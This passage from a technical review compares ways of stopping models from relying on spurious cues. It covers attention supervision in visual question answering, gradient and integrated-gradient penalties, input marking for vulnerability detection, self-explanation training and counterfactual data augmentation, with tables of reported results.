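The choice of regions the loss favoured made no difference on the test with changed answers. Shrestha and colleagues think the losses made the model forget the common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9, and every guided version did worse than the unguided model on the ordinary test. The researchers also tried a loss that used no regions and pushed the score of every answer towards zero. It reached 48.9 per cent on the test with changed answers when applied to 1 per cent of the training data.

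A model trained with HINT scored about 2 points higher on the ordinary test when the marked regions were relevant than when they were random, and it relied on relevant regions more often. But only 30 per cent of its correct answers depended mainly on one of the three most relevant regions.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that depends on having the right marks. It aligns gradients with the marks, and also trains the model to answer correctly when only the marked objects are visible and to be unsure when they are hidden. The table gives accuracy on three datasets with changed answers.

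| Marks | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| correct | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| random | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

The correct marks clearly caused these gains. But random marks are more harmful here than in the earlier experiment, because they train the model to answer from irrelevant objects and to be unsure when it has the relevant ones. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising attention weights directly, but dropped this after early tests suggested it didn't work.

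Faulty inputs may explain that failure. The models in these experiments receive a list of detected objects instead of the whole image, and the list often lacks the relevant object. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30 per cent of their training questions from GQA came with all the relevant objects. If the detector has labelled a cow as a horse, attention supervision trains the model to answer "cow" by attending to an object labelled "horse".

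They corrected the object lists in training and supervised the attention weights again. The table gives accuracy on test questions that had changed answers and for which the detector had found all the relevant objects.

| Objects in training | No guidance | Attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| as detected | 55.92 | 55.25 |
| corrected | 62.54 | 66.17 |

Attention supervision added 3.6 points once the marked objects were in the input. Correcting the objects without attention supervision added 6.6 points. On all the test questions with changed answers, including those with missing objects, attention supervision added only 1.4 points. It did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the questions depend more on common sense and the marks are less precise.

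Even on a test with changed answers, a model can answer correctly without using the right part of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz measured whether correct answers depended on the relevant objects. On one such test from GQA, a standard model answered 44.60 per cent of the questions correctly, but about two thirds of those answers (29.66 percentage points) didn't properly depend on the relevant objects. A higher score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that guidance made the model rely on the marked regions.

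## Do other ways of using the same knowledge work better?

People who know which inputs matter can use that knowledge without supervising attention. They can penalise a network's sensitivity to all other inputs, mark the important parts of the input, train the model to explain its answers, or change the training data so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. Penalties and changed data have worked well against planted cues, but most of those experiments used annotations of the cue itself, whereas attention supervision usually has annotations only of the important words.

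### Penalising sensitivity to the wrong inputs

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a loss that keeps the gradient of the output $f$, or its sensitivity, small for each input $x_i$ that shouldn't matter:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for these inputs and 0 for the others. In "awful film , truly !", it would be 1 for "film", the comma and the exclamation mark. An attention loss acts on one step of the computation, but this gradient covers every route from "!" to the label, including unguided heads, residual connections and copies of the signal at other words. Training is slower, though, because each training step has to differentiate the gradient itself.

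Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used such a penalty on a network that detects a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. The leaf samples were photographed on a nutrient gel at many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. The network was 99 per cent accurate, although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. It was recognising infected samples by the gel. A biologist marked the leaf tissue as the only relevant area, and the researchers penalised gradients outside it, in the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the input. They then tested the network on images with the gel replaced by average values. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where 50 is chance.

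| | Original images | Gel replaced by the average of the gel | Gel replaced by the average of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 99 | 81 | 50 |
| penalty | 95 | 87 | 82 |

The network lost a little accuracy on the original images, as we would expect if it gave up a useful cue, but was much more accurate when the gel no longer helped. With ordinary colour images, though, none of the tested settings made the network ignore the background completely.

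### How a network can evade the penalty

A gradient at a single point is a poor guide to how the output changes further away. Suppose a cue is either absent ($x = 0$) or present ($x = 1$), and the output is $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-k(x - 0.5)})$, a curve that gets steeper in the middle as $k$ grows.

| $k$ | Output without the cue | Output with the cue | Gradient at 0 and at 1 | Gradient at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
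| 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 5 |

The training examples lie only at 0 and 1. Raising $k$ from 4 to 20 almost eliminates the penalty but makes the network's output depend even more on the cue. Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and colleagues (2021) call this problem saturation in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*. For similar reasons, *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses relevance traced back through the layers, instead of raw gradients, to guide image transformers.

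One solution is to add up the gradients along the whole path from an uninformative input $x'$ to the real one. This gives the integrated gradient:

$$g_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with $x' = 0$, it equals the difference between the two outputs, which is 0.76 for $k = 4$ and almost 1 for $k = 20$, so the penalty grows as the network relies more on the cue.

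Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small convolutional network to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia. They added the loss $\lambda \sum_i g_i^2$ only for a list of words that name groups of people. Without this loss, the network gave "I am gay" a 91.5 per cent probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5 per cent. With it, the probabilities were 14.1 and 14.4 per cent.

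They also tested the network on template sentences that differed only in the group name. This tests the cue almost directly, which the attention experiments on hate speech did not do. Each error gap in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between each name's rate of false alarms (or missed toxic sentences) and the overall rate.

| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, template sentences | False-alarm gap | Missed-toxicity gap |
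|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| all group names replaced by one symbol | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| penalty on group names | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing the names necessarily closes the gaps, but it removes information the network needs. The penalty nearly closed the gaps without reducing performance on real comments. However, it also makes the network ignore group names used as insults.

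Liu and Avci also used the loss in the opposite direction, pulling the attributions of known toxic words up to 1. This helped a lot when they trained on only 1 or 5 per cent of the data, but the advantage shrank as the data grew, as it often does with attention supervision.

Training took 30 minutes instead of one, because the method computed gradients at 50 points along each path. With ten points it took six minutes. Erion and colleagues reduced the computation further by drawing one random point at each training step, since the errors average out over many steps. On artificial data, this removed a network's dependence on an unwanted feature in less than a sixth of the time integrated gradients took.

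### Searching for the worst case

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient in the neighbourhood of each example:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

The change $\xi$ affects only the inputs that shouldn't matter, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. For the steep curve above, a search within 0.5 of each example would find the gradient of 5, but a search within 0.1 would find a gradient of only about 0.007, so the neighbourhood has to be fairly large.

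Finding the true maximum takes too long, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling or a step-by-step search. On smaller networks, they can also compute an upper limit on the gradient. For text, they swap listed cue words for other words on the list.

One experiment tested BERT on film reviews with a planted cue. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", but each test review contained one of the two words chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard deviations.

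| Training | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| gradient penalty at the text itself | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| worst of several random swaps | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| worst swap found by search | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

The worst group is presumably the reviews in which the planted word pointed to the wrong label, so this is much like a flipped-cue test. In the experiment with planted punctuation, BERT with attention supervision never scored above 0.27 on such a test. But the experiments differ, because here the penalty acted on known cue words, and each review contained only one of the planted words instead of a symbol repeated throughout. Anyone who knows the cue words could also just delete them, which the comparison doesn't include.

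The new penalty also helped with a cue that had not been added deliberately. In a set of skin lesion photographs, about half of the benign cases include a coloured patch. The single-point penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 51.7 to 63.0 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent. With random sampling, worst-group accuracy was 78.2 per cent and average accuracy was 87.3 per cent.

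Some of the success of these methods may have little to do with the marks. Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images with a mask and the weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large parameters. On digits with a planted grey patch, changing the share of masks did not affect the accuracy of several methods, including their own search method, but changing the weight decay affected it a lot. Similarly, in the random-token control, an extra loss often helped regardless of the words it favoured. The version with a guaranteed limit was an exception. It needed no weight decay and failed only when there were no masks at all, but its accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the size of the network.

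Of the errors in the masks, enlarging the masked area did the most harm, because the mask then covered part of what the network needed. Shrinking it did little harm. Rao and colleagues found that boxes around the relevant object could safely be too large. In both cases, it seems safer to leave part of a misleading cue unpenalised than to penalise real evidence. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that when there are several misleading cues, suppressing one may make the network rely more on the others.

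### Marking the input itself

A simpler method adds the marks to the text and leaves the model to learn how to use them. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) tests this with models that detect security flaws in C and C++ programs. A separate program listed the suspect statements, such as those that reserve memory or copy text into a buffer. The researchers either put special tokens around each piece of these statements or copied the statements to the front of the code, then fine-tuned four models on four datasets.

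Copying the statements raised the F1 score in 11 of the 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 points and by 1.8 points on average. The special tokens helped in only 7, and with one model and dataset they lowered F1 from 58.79 to 4.67. The models could read only 512 tokens, so any added text could push code out of the input, which may explain this drop.

This method guarantees only that the model receives the information. Unlike attention supervision, it also needs marks for every new program, although here software produced them with almost no effort. The marks identify statements worth checking, but not whether they are faulty. In one dataset, sound programs contained as many suspect statements as faulty programs did (about 111 each), so the model still had to examine the code.

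The models' attention overlapped more with the suspect statements after the change. But the researchers also counted the copies as suspect statements, which makes some extra overlap likely by chance. CodeBERT's overlap rose even on the two datasets where its F1 fell. The researchers report no control with randomly chosen statements.

### Training models to write out their reasons

Models can also be trained to write explanations along with their answers. If one sentence describes a family playing in the sea and another describes them sitting down to dinner, the model learns to answer "contradiction" and then explain that they can't do both at once. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tests this on six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters, using sentence pairs and common-sense questions.

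On sentence pairs, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training data were scarce. With more data, they made all the models except the larger BART worse on some tests of reliance on cues. The T5 models did worse with explanations on HANS, the test of grammatical shortcuts, at every training set size. Results on the common-sense questions were less consistent. Within each family, explanations generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

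The study also includes a control that shuffles the explanations, so that each is paired with the wrong example. The table shows the accuracy of the larger BART model with 1,000 training pairs, and the change in percentage points with each kind of explanation. In the hard pairs, words that usually go with one label appear with another.

| Explanations | Ordinary test | Pairs that people edited to change the label | Hard pairs | HANS |
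|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.62 | 71.20 | 73.82 | 50.18 |
| matching | +1.05 | +1.75 | +2.04 | +0.44 |
| shuffled | −0.59 | −2.11 | −2.51 | +0.86 |

The content of the explanations evidently mattered, except on HANS, where the model's accuracy was near chance. But not every true explanation helped. On the common-sense questions, explaining why the right answer was correct raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

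These models give the label first, so the label need not depend on the reasons that follow. An attention loss at least acts on the computation that produces the label. People also have to write the explanations, which takes more effort than highlighting.

Newer evidence is also mixed. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested models on planted cues and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes a model trained on questions with a planted cue in the accompanying text. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, it accounted for 20 per cent of the errors after one pass through the data with written reasoning. After the next pass, in which internal vectors began to replace the written steps, it accounted for nearly all of them. The written steps may have limited the cue's influence, but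 by the end of the next pass the model had also trained for longer on data containing the cue. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained on written reasoning can still produce plausible steps while relying on shortcuts.

### Changing the data

All these methods leave the misleading cue in the data as a good predictor of the label. Counterfactual examples remove this correlation. An annotator changes only the words that determine the label, so that "awful film , truly !" becomes "wonderful film , truly !" with a positive label. In the earlier example, "!" occurred in 90 of 100 negative reviews and 10 of 100 positive ones. If a rewritten copy of every review is added, "!" occurs in 100 of 200 negative reviews and 100 of 200 positive ones, so it no longer predicts the label. The annotator doesn't need to know that the exclamation mark is a cue. This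 is a major advantage over penalties on listed cue words, but rewriting a text takes more work than underlining a few words in it.

*Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) summarises evidence that models trained with such twins lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than ordinary models did. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) tested the effect of replacing words at random. Replacing words in the highlighted evidence made models worse, while replacing words in the rest of the text often made them better on unfamiliar data. Someone who has only highlights could therefore try randomly replacing the other words, which requires no manual rewriting. More recent work, such as *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), uses counterfactual examples to train models that select a rationale, and uses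 human highlights only for testing.

Katakkar and colleagues also tested two other uses of highlights. The first is to train a model to predict the highlights along with the label. The second is to train one network to extract the important words and another to classify the text from those words alone. This second method constrains the model much more than attention supervision does, because a cue that the extracting network leaves out can't reach the classifier. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after training on 1,200 film reviews, averaged over five runs.

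| Test data | Labels only | Also predicting highlights | Extracted words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 |

The gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews are large. On Amazon, predicting the highlights worked just as well when only a quarter of the training reviews had them. When Herrewijnen and colleagues supervised BERT's attention on the same collection of film reviews, its F1 score on Yelp rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. But their unguided model also did worse than the unguided model here, so the difference may come from the training set-up.

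Using only the extracted words lowered BERT's F1 score on sentence pairs from 88.7 to 77.7. Katakkar and colleagues note that annotators had highlighted about 80 per cent of the distinct words in that dataset at least once, compared with 21 per cent in the film reviews. Few words suggest a contradiction by themselves, whereas a word such as "amazing" nearly always suggests praise.

### Comparisons on equal terms

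Schramowski and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with changes to the training data, using the same network. Their images of clothing had a grey patch in one corner whose shade matched the label in training but was random in the test. Test accuracy was 48 per cent without correction and 85 per cent with the penalty. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomised patch instead gave 82 per cent, and adding three copies gave 85. Three copies worked as well as the penalty and don't require a network with gradients, but they make the training set four times as large. The cue was a known patch of pixels, which is much easier to randomise than most cues in text.

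That comparison doesn't include attention supervision. Ferreira and colleagues did compare attention with gradients on one sentiment classifier, and gradient guidance did no better.

Steenhoek and colleagues also tried raising the attention weights of the suspect statements directly and saw no improvement. This result favours copying the statements into the input, but they describe their attempt as naive and give no figures for it. A brief literature search found no study comparing attention supervision with counterfactual data or written explanations on the same model and examples.
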